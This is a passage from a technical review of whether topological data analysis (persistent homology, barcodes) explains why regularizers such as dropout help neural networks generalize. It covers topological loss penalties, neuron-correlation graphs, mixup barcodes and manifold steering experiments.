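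Searches up to December 2026 found no study that applies Tan and colleagues' tests to networks that differ in dropout, batch normalization or weight decay. Such a study would need many random starts at each regularization strength, and the generalization gap would have to vary measurably between those starts. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 90%, the sampling error of the accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points. Using the same images for every network removes part of this error from the comparison, but a real relation between topology and the gap would still be hard to detect if the gaps at one strength differed by only a few tenths of a point.

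## Adding a topological term to the training loss

To avoid confounds such as the learning rate, researchers can change the topology directly. They add a term to the loss that favours certain barcodes, then check whether the network does better on unseen data. Such terms have lowered test error in small experiments, most clearly when only a few hundred labelled images are available. The gains may not come from topology, because simpler penalties on distances sometimes produce much of the same improvement. One successful penalty also weakens the correlations between neurons, whereas dropout strengthens them.

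### Moving the ends of a bar

Training needs a gradient, which gives the direction in which each activation should move to lower the loss. A barcode has one because a single edge sets each end of each bar. A β0 bar ends at the length of one edge of the minimum spanning tree. A loop's bar begins at the length of the edge that closes the loop and ends at the length of the longest edge in the triangle that finally fills it. If that edge joins points x and y, its length changes fastest when x and y move directly apart:

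∂‖x − y‖/∂x = (x − y)/‖x − y‖, and the opposite for y

Take three activations on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3. The edge AB ends one bar at 1, and BC ends the other at 2. Suppose the penalty is the sum of |d − 1.5| over the two bars, where d is a bar's death. The penalty starts at 1. The gradient step pushes A and B apart because the first bar is too short, and pulls B and C together because the second is too long, so B moves right in both cases. With a step size of 0.1, A moves to −0.1, B to 1.2 and C to 2.9. The bars now end at 1.3 and 1.7, and the penalty has fallen to 0.4. If the penalty were total persistence instead, the two pulls on B would cancel, and only A and C would move.

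In a network, the points cannot move independently. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients, turns the desired movements into weight changes that also move the activations of every other image. As with weight decay, the penalty is multiplied by a chosen strength and added to the ordinary loss.

### Ties, sparse gradients and cost

The gradient jumps when two edges have the same length. Suppose A and B are close together and C is equally far from both. The second bar ends at the shorter of AC and BC, so a tiny movement of C changes which pair the gradient acts on. If the penalty shortens bars, C moves toward whichever point is nearer, and a rounding error can determine which one that is. If the penalty lengthens bars, training stretches AC until it is longer than BC, then switches to BC, and can zigzag between the two.

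Exact ties are rare in practice, but training steps often cross from one side of a tie to the other. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps still converges under mild conditions. The proof does not establish how quickly the method converges or how good the final barcode is.

Gradients can also be sparse. One loop's bar depends on two edges, so a step that lengthens it moves at most four points, even in a cloud of a thousand. A penalty on all the β0 bars is less affected because the spanning tree includes every point. Carrière and colleagues describe several remedies. One computes gradients on both sides of nearby ties and combines them. Another moves neighbouring points along with the chosen endpoints, by an amount that falls with distance. A third averages the gradients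 from many small samples of the cloud.

The barcode has to be recomputed at every training step, so computing time matters more here than when measuring a finished network. In *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers*, Wong, Lee and Yan (2025) timed 100 steps of a penalty that compares full barcodes of pieces and loops. The 100 steps took 2.0 seconds for 256 points in the plane and 10.4 seconds for 512.

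How much a topological term slows training depends on the network. *Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology* (2024) uses penalties that push activations towards the topology and intrinsic dimension of the quantity the network predicts. Computed from 100 points, these penalties raised the training time of a two-layer network from 9 to 617 seconds. For a ResNet-50 that estimates depth from images, they raised it from 1,929 to 1,980 seconds with 100 points, and to 2,370 seconds with 300.

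### Setting the spacing within a class

The penalty in the three-point example comes from Hofer, Graf and colleagues (2020), in *Topologically Densified Distributions*. They apply it to the last hidden layer, which has 128 neurons. Each training batch consists of eight groups of 16 images, and all the images in a group belong to one class. The penalty is

Σ |d − β|

where the sum runs over the 15 finite β0 bars of each group. (This β is a target distance, not a Betti number.)

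Their argument for the penalty concerns images that the network has not seen. Call a group connected if every edge of its spanning tree is shorter than β. Choose any region of the activation space, let p be the share of the class that falls inside it, and let q be the share that falls inside it or within β of it. If a group of b images has some members in the region, some farther than β from it and none in between, the group cannot be connected. So if c is the probability that a random group is connected,

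(p + 1 − q)^b − p^b − (1 − q)^b ≤ 1 − c

For groups of 16 and a region that holds 10% of the class, c = 0.9 implies that at least 22.6% of the class lies in the region or within β of it. Raising c to 0.99 increases this minimum to 34.5%. If the region surrounds correctly classified training images, a higher c therefore means that more of the unseen images must lie close to them. This helps only if the area within β of the region is also on the correct side of the boundary between classes.

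The argument justifies only shortening bars longer than β, but the penalty also lengthens shorter ones. It therefore keeps the images of a class at a certain spacing, whereas neural collapse would bring them to a single point. Hofer and colleagues found that this worked better than only shortening the long bars, but they have no formal explanation.

They tested it on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with 250 to 1,000 labelled training images. The ordinary networks already used batch normalization and weight decay, and all except the MNIST network used dropout. The table gives test error. The third column is for the best of five other penalties, four on the statistics of the same layer and one on how sharply the output responds to changes in the input, and the fourth is for grouping images by class without any penalty.

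| Training images | Ordinary training | Best other penalty | Grouping only | Grouping and topological penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 250 | 7.1% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| SVHN, 250 | 30.1% | 28.2% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 39.4% | 38.2% | 38.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 29.5% | 29.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |

The comparison favors the other columns, which give the lowest test error that any tested setting achieved, while the last column uses a β chosen on a small validation set. Every network fitted its training data perfectly, so any drop in test error is an equal drop in the generalization gap. On SVHN, the penalty lowered the error by 4.2 points beyond the effect of grouping, but with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, almost all of the improvement came from grouping.

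Two gaps remain in the explanation. Hofer and colleagues checked that the class concentrates around the training images by comparing a network trained on 500 images with one trained on 1,000, and found more concentration in the second. Both networks were trained with the penalty, so this does not show that the penalty caused the concentration. The other penalties also differ from the topological one in more than topology. Several shrink the variance or covariance of the activations, but none sets a target distance. A penalty that held the average distance between images of a class at a chosen value would be a closer comparison.

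### Weakening the strongest correlations

Among the competition networks of equal depth, the ones whose β0 bars died later in the neuron graph tended to perform better. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence*, turned this observation into a penalty. As in the earlier neuron graphs, the distance between two neurons is 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation over a batch of images. The penalty has two versions:

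T₁ = −Σ (1 − |r|)

T₂ = −½ · mean(1 − |r|) + ½ · standard deviation(1 − |r|)

T₁ and T₂ both use only the edges of the minimum spanning tree. Lowering T₁ weakens the correlations along the tree, and lowering T₂ also makes those correlations more equal.

In the earlier graph of four neurons, the tree's correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so T₁ is −0.8. Its gradient with respect to the other three correlations is zero. Ballester and colleagues wanted to reduce the correlations in the tree, which include each neuron's strongest correlation, and leave the rest alone, because some redundancy between neurons may be useful. For comparison, they tested a penalty on the average of all the correlations.

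The experiments used three fully connected networks on MNIST and eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Using every neuron was not feasible for CIFAR-10, so those experiments used the most active 0.5% of each hidden layer and the whole output layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with each CIFAR-10 figure averaged over four networks. L² is weight decay.

| Penalty | MNIST, three hidden layers | Same, with dropout | MNIST, five hidden layers | CIFAR-10, no dropout | CIFAR-10, dropout |
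|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 50.1 | 63.6 | 68.05 | 67.75 |
| L² | 91.9 | 53.1 | 87.8 | 68.23 | 68.23 |
| All correlations | 92.3 | 53.0 | 88.1 | 68.08 | 68.35 |
| T₁ | 92.8 | 54.7 | 88.3 | 68.78 | 69.60 |
| T₂ | 92.3 | 54.0 | 87.9 | 69.43 | 69.48 |

The largest gain, from 63.6% to 88.3%, is the least informative, because an MNIST network with 63.6% accuracy has trained badly and every penalty raised its accuracy about equally. The comparison with the unpenalized network also favors the penalties. The researchers tried nine strengths for each penalty and kept the one with the best validation accuracy, while the unpenalized network had no strength to tune. Choosing the best of nine training runs can raise accuracy even if the penalty does nothing.

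The comparison among penalties is fairer because each was tried at the same nine strengths. Across the eleven networks, T₂ was significantly better than penalizing all the correlations (p = 0.036), but T₁ was not (p = 0.159). Neither was significantly better than L² (p = 0.122 for T₂ and 0.380 for T₁). The CIFAR-10 results give some support for penalizing only the correlations in the tree. Penalizing an equal number of correlations, chosen at random or because they are the largest, would test whether the tree itself matters.

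### Penalties that use the expected shape of the output

*Topological Regularization for Dense Prediction* (Fu and Nelson, 2021) studies networks that predict a value or label for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera or the type of object it belongs to. The correct output often has a simple shape, with a few connected regions or a few peaks. A barcode can describe this shape if the filtration adds grid positions in order of their values. For example, if a row of activations is 3, 1, 2 and the filtration runs from high to low, one piece appears at 3, another appears at 2, and they merge at 1. The smaller peak has a bar of length 1, and a penalty on that bar would lower the 2 and raise the 1.

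Fu and Nelson found that the topology of the output can also appear in a network's internal activations. They therefore applied the penalty to those activations, which reduced the computation needed. They reported faster convergence and better test results on several problems. The penalty applies to the pattern of activations within one image, so it involves neither an input cloud nor a neuron graph. Unlike dropout and weight decay, it also gives the network information about the right answer, which could account for some of the gain.

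Other topological penalties act on the decision boundary or the weights rather than on activations. *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2018) introduces a penalty that simplifies the boundary between classes, for instance by removing small isolated pieces. Birdal and colleagues proposed penalizing the persistent homology dimension of the path that the weights take during training. Success with either penalty would not show that the shape of the activations matters.

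### Generative models and language models

To make topological penalties faster to compute, Wong and colleagues replace one large barcode with many small ones, each from a sample of four points. Four points can have at most one loop, and a short formula gives its birth and death. The formula uses the distances from each point to the farthest and second-farthest of the others. The loop is born at the largest of the second-farthest distances and dies at the smallest of the farthest ones. For the unit square, these values are 1 and √2, as before. If the death value is not larger than the birth value, there is no loop. A graphics processor can apply the formula to thousands of samples at once, so 100 training steps with 1,024 samples took 0.61 seconds for both 256 and 512 points. Wong and colleagues also prove that the gradient has no jumps if the data have a smooth distribution.

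Wong and colleagues used the penalty in generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The penalty measures how much the clouds of real and generated images differ in topology inside the discriminator. The generator learns to reduce this difference and the discriminator to increase it, so the aim is not to make the activations simpler. After this training, which needs no labels, they froze the discriminator and trained a small classifier on its output with 200 labelled images. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten repetitions, in percent. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

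| Dataset | Classifier trained on the labels alone | Discriminator without penalty | Discriminator with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.5 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 67.2 | 62.7 | 76.8 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 48.4 | 47.8 | 75.8 |

These are the largest gains of any penalty described here, but topology may not account for all of them. For connected pieces, the method samples only two points at a time, and the length of the single finite bar is the distance between them. That half of the penalty compares distributions of pairwise distances, which requires no topology. Comparing the full penalty with one on those distances alone would show how much the loops add.

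Penalties with a topological component have also reached language models. Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on example conversations. They represent each prompt by its average activation in the last layer and each example answer by the average of its input embeddings. They then build a minimum spanning tree on all these points and keep the edges that join a prompt to an answer. The penalty for each such edge is

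1 − cos(angle between the edge and the model's own step)

where the model's own step runs from its average activation on the prompt to its average activation on the answer. The tree only chooses the directions, and no bar length appears in the loss. The number of edges it supplies can also vary greatly. If the prompts and the answers formed two tight, well-separated groups, the tree would have a single edge between them, and the penalty would apply to only one prompt.

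Pan and colleagues tested other ways of choosing the direction, scoring the answers with a separate model trained on human preferences.

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 64.2 |
| Towards a random answer | 64.6 |
| Towards the prompt's own answer | 66.1 |
| Towards the nearest answer | 66.8 |
| Along the tree's edges | 67.8 |

Choosing the nearest answer gives 2.6 of the 3.6 points gained, so the tree contributes at most the remaining 1.0. Each setting had one training run, and the reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs. The researchers also trained models to prefer better answers over worse ones, with a penalty that uses no persistent homology. This raised the score on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, from 84.5 to 87.2, and adding a spanning tree raised it only to 87.4.

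*TopoTuner* (2026) uses topology to choose which of a language model's weight matrices to train during fine-tuning, rather than adding a topological penalty to the loss.

### Dropout strengthens what the penalty weakens

In Zhang and colleagues' 2022 experiment, dropout strengthened the correlations along the spanning tree of the neuron graph and improved accuracy. Ballester's penalty is also meant to improve accuracy, but it weakens such correlations.

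The two studies measure almost the same thing. The area under Zhang's β0 curves equals −T₁ if we leave out the component that never merges. Dropout lowered this area, whereas the penalty lowers the loss when the area increases. Both studies used fully connected networks on MNIST and included all the hidden neurons, so different definitions of correlation do not explain why dropout and the penalty act in opposite directions.

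Other differences could matter. Zhang and colleagues measured correlations in finished networks, while the penalty acts on batches of 256 images during training. Dropout is normally on during training, and its random masks weaken the measured correlations. On CIFAR-10 the penalty also covers only the most active neurons of convolutional networks and the output layer. Dropout may affect these neurons differently from an average hidden neuron, since the study of total correlation found that dropout's effect differed between the first hidden layer and later ones.

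Even if dropout and the penalty push the same correlations in opposite directions, both can improve a network. Dropout could help in some other way, such as by making the network tolerate missing neurons, and strengthen correlations as a side effect. If those correlations limit dropout's benefit, as they might, adding the penalty should help networks with dropout more than those without. The CIFAR-10 results fit this prediction: T₁ raised accuracy by 1.85 points with dropout and 0.73 without, and T₂ raised it by 1.73 with dropout and 1.38 without. But each average covers only four networks, and dropout alone did not improve their accuracy. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 50.1%. These results therefore cannot show how the penalty interacts with dropout when dropout improves accuracy.

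The success of a penalty does not show that ordinary regularizers help by making the same change. Batch normalization weakened correlations in the 2022 experiment, as the penalty does, but it also changes the scale of the activations and the speed of training, either of which could account for its benefit. To test whether dropout helps by strengthening correlations, researchers could choose a task on which it clearly improves accuracy and add the penalty at a strength that returns the correlations to their level in ordinary networks. If the benefit of dropout disappeared, it would probably depend on the stronger correlations, provided that the penalty did not harm networks trained without dropout. If the benefit stayed the same or grew, the stronger correlations would be a side effect.

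## From a topological difference to an explanation

The claim that a regularizer helps because it changes the topology needs several kinds of evidence.

1. The difference in topology appears again when researchers retrain both kinds of network from new random starts.
2. It accounts for behaviour better than simpler statistics do, such as the size of the activations or the average correlation between neurons.
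3. It survives a null model, so it disappears when researchers scramble the data in a way that preserves those simpler statistics.
4. The loop, cluster or cavity corresponds to something the network computes.
5. Changing that feature, and as little else as possible, changes how the network behaves.

A measure can be useful without meeting all five conditions. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) compared familiar and unfamiliar images in the last hidden layer of two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The bars of the unfamiliar images were longer on average. This difference could serve as a warning sign even if it arose only because unfamiliar images scatter more widely, which would lengthen every bar, but it would not explain why the network misclassifies those images.

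A topological explanation of regularization links the regularizer to the topology of the activations, and that topology to performance. Researchers choose the regularizer, so training networks with and without it is already an experiment on the first link. *Topological Causal Effects* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides statistics for estimating how much an intervention changes persistent homology. Researchers in many other fields don't have the advantage of choosing the intervention. According to the review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026), topological summaries can detect transitions but usually don't establish which interactions or interventions caused them.

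The link from topology to performance is harder to test because researchers don't set the topology directly. Studies of other geometric properties have the same problem. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) describes its findings as observational and says that causal claims would require experiments such as activation patching, which replaces activations inside a running network.

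### The same barcode with different labels

A barcode depends only on the distances between activations, so it stays the same when their class labels change. For example, eight activations might lie on a line, with four at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and four at 10, 11, 12 and 13. The β0 barcode has six bars ending at 1 and one ending at 7, where the two groups join. If each group is one class, a cut at 6.5 classifies every point correctly, including new points from the same groups. If the labels are random, the barcode is the same, but no rule can be expected to classify more than about 50% of new points correctly.

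Computing a separate barcode for each class solves this problem. With correct labels, each class has three bars ending at 1. If shuffling puts the points at 0, 2, 10 and 12 in one class, its bars end at 2, 2 and 8, and the long bar shows that the class is split between two places. Loops would be less useful here. *HOLE* (2025), which describes a method for visualizing activations, points out that a loop describes the shape of one class, not whether it is separate from the others.

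Computing a separate barcode for each class misses changes in which each class keeps its shape but the classes move relative to each other. Suppose one class has points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other has points at either 10, 11, 12 and 13 or 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Each class has three bars ending at 1 in both arrangements, but the classes overlap only in the second. A barcode of all eight points would differ between the two arrangements in this example, though it would not show how each class affects the other's bars.

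Wagner, Arustamyan and colleagues (2026), in *Mixup Barcodes*, designed a method that does. They start with the barcode of class A, add the points of class B, and record how much sooner each of A's features ends. A bar from b to d gets a third number, d′, the threshold at which the feature ends once B is present. Then

mixup = d − d′

mixup percentage = (d − d′) / (d − b)

When the two classes on the line overlap, each of A's finite bars ends at 0.5 instead of 1, so A's mixup percentage is 50%. It is 0% when the classes are far apart.

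For loops, mixup measures how much sooner the other class fills the hole. In the toy layer, suppose an image of another class has activations (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of the unit square. It is 0.71 from every corner, so when the sides of the square enter at 1, four triangles fill the square. The loop, which lasted from 1 to √2 without this point, now fills as soon as it forms, so its mixup percentage is 100%. No straight line can separate the middle point from the corners, so the high mixup reflects an obstacle for a linear classifier.

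But mixup can also be high when the classes are easy to separate. If a third neuron moves the middle point 0.5 out of the plane of the square, its distance from each corner grows only to 0.87. The triangles still enter at 1 and mixup is still 100%, but a flat plane now separates the classes. A layer with hundreds of neurons has many directions in which this can happen.

Wagner and colleagues tracked mixup across the layers of a five-layer network as it trained. With three MNIST digits, the network reached 99% test accuracy and mixup fell. With three classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached only 76%, and mixup generally remained much higher. They take this to support the idea that entangled classes make training harder. However, the raw photographs already had more mixup than the raw digits, often about ten times as much. The comparison also covers only two datasets and no regularizers.

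Comparing regularizers on the same images would avoid the first problem. Every network would need the same sample, because leaving out points of class B can only lower the total mixup.

### Rotation, translation and scale

Even a barcode that takes labels into account doesn't capture where the cloud lies relative to the next layer's weights. Suppose one class lies near (1, 0) and the other near (−1, 0), and a neuron in the next layer computes the first coordinate. The sign of this number classifies every image correctly. Rotating the cloud by 90 degrees brings the number close to 0 for both classes, and rotating it by 180 degrees makes the sign wrong for every image. Rotation preserves all distances, so the barcode of the whole cloud, the barcode of each class and the mixup barcode stay the same.

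Adding the same vector to a layer's activations for every input also preserves all distances, so the barcode of that layer's cloud stays the same. Researchers use this operation, called steering, to change a language model's answers. A model's behaviour can therefore change without the topology changing at the layer where the vector is added.

Fair comparisons of barcodes often require dividing by the size of the point cloud, which may remove information that the network uses. The length of a steering vector, for example, can matter as much as its direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different lengths. Because Hewitt trained the vector to have this effect, the result does not show that ordinary activations work the same way.

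### The case for barcodes

Barcodes ignore rotation, which makes them useful for comparing networks. Two networks trained from different random starts can have clouds rotated relative to each other, with the next layer's weights rotated to match. Such networks can have the same outputs and the same barcodes. Comparing barcodes doesn't require matching the neurons in one network to those in the other. The networks can also have different widths, since a cloud of 300 images has 299 finite β0 bars whether the layer has 64 neurons or 4,096.

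A table of the distances between images has the same advantages and also records which images are close together. But comparing two tables entry by entry requires the same images in both, while barcodes can be compared even if the images differ.

Barcodes can also point to a structure that other methods then confirm, as Fourier analysis did for the loop in networks that learn modular addition. And they can reveal changes that a coarse test of behaviour misses. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, and in three of them the topology changed while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed near 2–3%. The models' next-word probabilities, a finer measure of behaviour, did change. But fine-tuning alters the weights, which could change the barcode and the probabilities separately, so this result does not show that one change caused the other.

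### Are neurons the right nodes?

A neuron graph, unlike an input cloud, requires the assumption that single neurons are meaningful units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Studies of language models in late 2026 found more support for treating neurons as meaningful units.

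In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. These neurons are in the transformer's fully connected (MLP) layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains that each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, a running total that later layers use. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John.

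This result supports treating neurons as units of output, but a correlation graph depends on when they are active. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 100 are about software and another 100 about the Gospels. One neuron is active only on the software texts, another only on the Gospel texts, and a "John" neuron on both. If each outputs 1 when active and 0 otherwise, the software and Gospel neurons have a correlation of only 0.11 in absolute value. But each has a correlation of 0.67 with the "John" neuron, so all three join into one piece at that threshold. A low β0 could therefore come from neurons that link unrelated topics, as well as from groups of neurons that encode similar features.

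The graph also combines a neuron's positive and negative activations in one node, although these two sides, or poles, can have different jobs. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Giving each pole its own node would suit such models better. ReLU neurons don't need this because their activations are never negative.

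Some edges in a neuron graph may also reflect weak activations that hardly affect the output, because an ordinary correlation includes them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in another Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Removing weak activations before computing the correlations would show how much the graph depends on them.

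The cut-off would have to vary between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed each model a 2.9% rise in loss and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each word or word fragment, while the largest had to keep 21.5%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons because it has so many more in total.

Other units may make worse nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. If so, the coordinates of the residual stream would make poor nodes.

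The regularizer comparisons used much smaller image classifiers, where neurons may be better or worse units of analysis. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same. Batch normalization also changes the architecture, so it could change what the nodes of a neuron graph represent as well as how strongly they correlate.

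The graph's edges can come from interventions instead of correlations. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, changes the input so that a chosen group of neurons becomes less active, then tests which other neurons change. Each resulting simplex is directed from the chosen group to a neuron that responds. In small hand-built networks, the method recovered the designed pathways.

The complexes from the trained networks had up to 365 simplices, compared with at most 23 for the hand-built networks. Networks with random weights gave complexes of similar size to the trained ones, so training may not be what creates the complex structure. For one architecture, five of the twelve complexes from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same class.

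Bleher suppresses neurons by changing the input, so an edge can run from a later layer to an earlier one, even though signals travel only forwards. Such an edge shows that two neurons change together along a path of inputs, not that one acts on the other.

### Steering along loops and curves

The strongest causal evidence about the shape of activations comes from work that doesn't use barcodes. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday. They averaged the activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages, one for each day, lay in order around a loop, and they fitted a smooth curve through them.

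They then replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one day to another and ran the rest of the computation. The model's answer moved through the days in order when the path followed the loop, but jumped between non-adjacent days when the path went straight across.

To score the paths, they also fitted a curve through the model's normal outputs, each of which is a list of probabilities. The distance between two outputs p and q is

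−ln Σ √(p_i q_i)

which is 0 when they are identical. The table gives the average distance from the steered outputs to the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs.

| Answers | Fitted curve | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | closed loop | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | closed loop | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | open curve | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
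| Ages | open curve | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the other direction, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. For days of the week, the path they found matched the fitted activation curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42).

These experiments show that an activation's position along the curve affects the answer, but not that the hole in the loop matters. Following the curve helped about as much for letters and ages, which lie on open curves with no hole, as it did for days and months.

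Two other studies also suggest that curvature can make straight-line steering work poorly, even without a loop. *Curveball Steering* (2026) used artificial activations on surfaces with adjustable curvature and found that straight-line steering failed badly when the curvature was high. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering along the curve kept a language model's outputs closer to their target than straight-line steering did. The target averages ranged from 300 to 700, a range that does not wrap around.

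A loop can form even when the quantity represented is not cyclic. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives up and down a valley. Moving an activation along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted frames. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a test of the hypothesis that the curve represents position. Yet the curve is closed, because the two ends of the car's track have similar activations. A barcode with one long-lived loop might therefore lead a researcher to conclude that position is cyclic, even though the two ends are far apart.

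### The missing experiment

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that added or removed a topological feature in a trained network's activations and measured the effect on its outputs. The searches did not cover recurrent models of grid cells (brain cells whose joint activity forms a torus), so such a study may exist there.

The closest study found was *Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026). It uses β0 barcodes to choose which activations to average, then builds an ordinary steering vector from the averages. In five of the six language models tested, this vector separated two kinds of prompt only slightly better than a plain difference of averages. The intervention itself doesn't target a topological feature. Penalties such as those of Ballester and colleagues do change one, the spanning tree of the neuron graph, but training with them also changes the rest of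 the network.

Removing a loop directly would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a unit circle, so that their loop lasts from a distance threshold of 0.87 to 1.95. Multiplying every angle by 0.7, measured from Thursday, keeps the days in order but opens a gap of 144 degrees between Sunday and Monday, so the loop no longer appears at any threshold. But Sunday's new position is close to Saturday's old one, so the model would probably answer "Saturday" instead of "Sunday". That error would come from moving Sunday's point, not from removing the loop.

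The difficulty is general because, after training, an ordinary classifier processes each image separately. Each later layer can respond to the position of a single point, but not to a loop in the input cloud. The shape of the whole cloud could still matter for generalization, because the positions of the training images affect what the later layers learn and how they treat new images nearby.

A fairer test would therefore let the later layers adapt. Researchers could freeze the early layers, remove the loop, retrain the later layers and measure accuracy on unseen data. As a control, they would distort the cloud by the same average amount without removing the loop. The altered activations should also stay close to those the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that unusual activations can switch on pathways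 that are inactive on ordinary inputs. A change in behaviour may then reveal little about how the network normally works.

To test a regularizer, researchers would alter a topological feature that reliably differs between regularized and ordinary networks. If that feature explains the regularizer's benefit, removing it from the regularized networks should widen their generalization gap by more than the control distortion does, and adding it to ordinary networks should narrow their gap.
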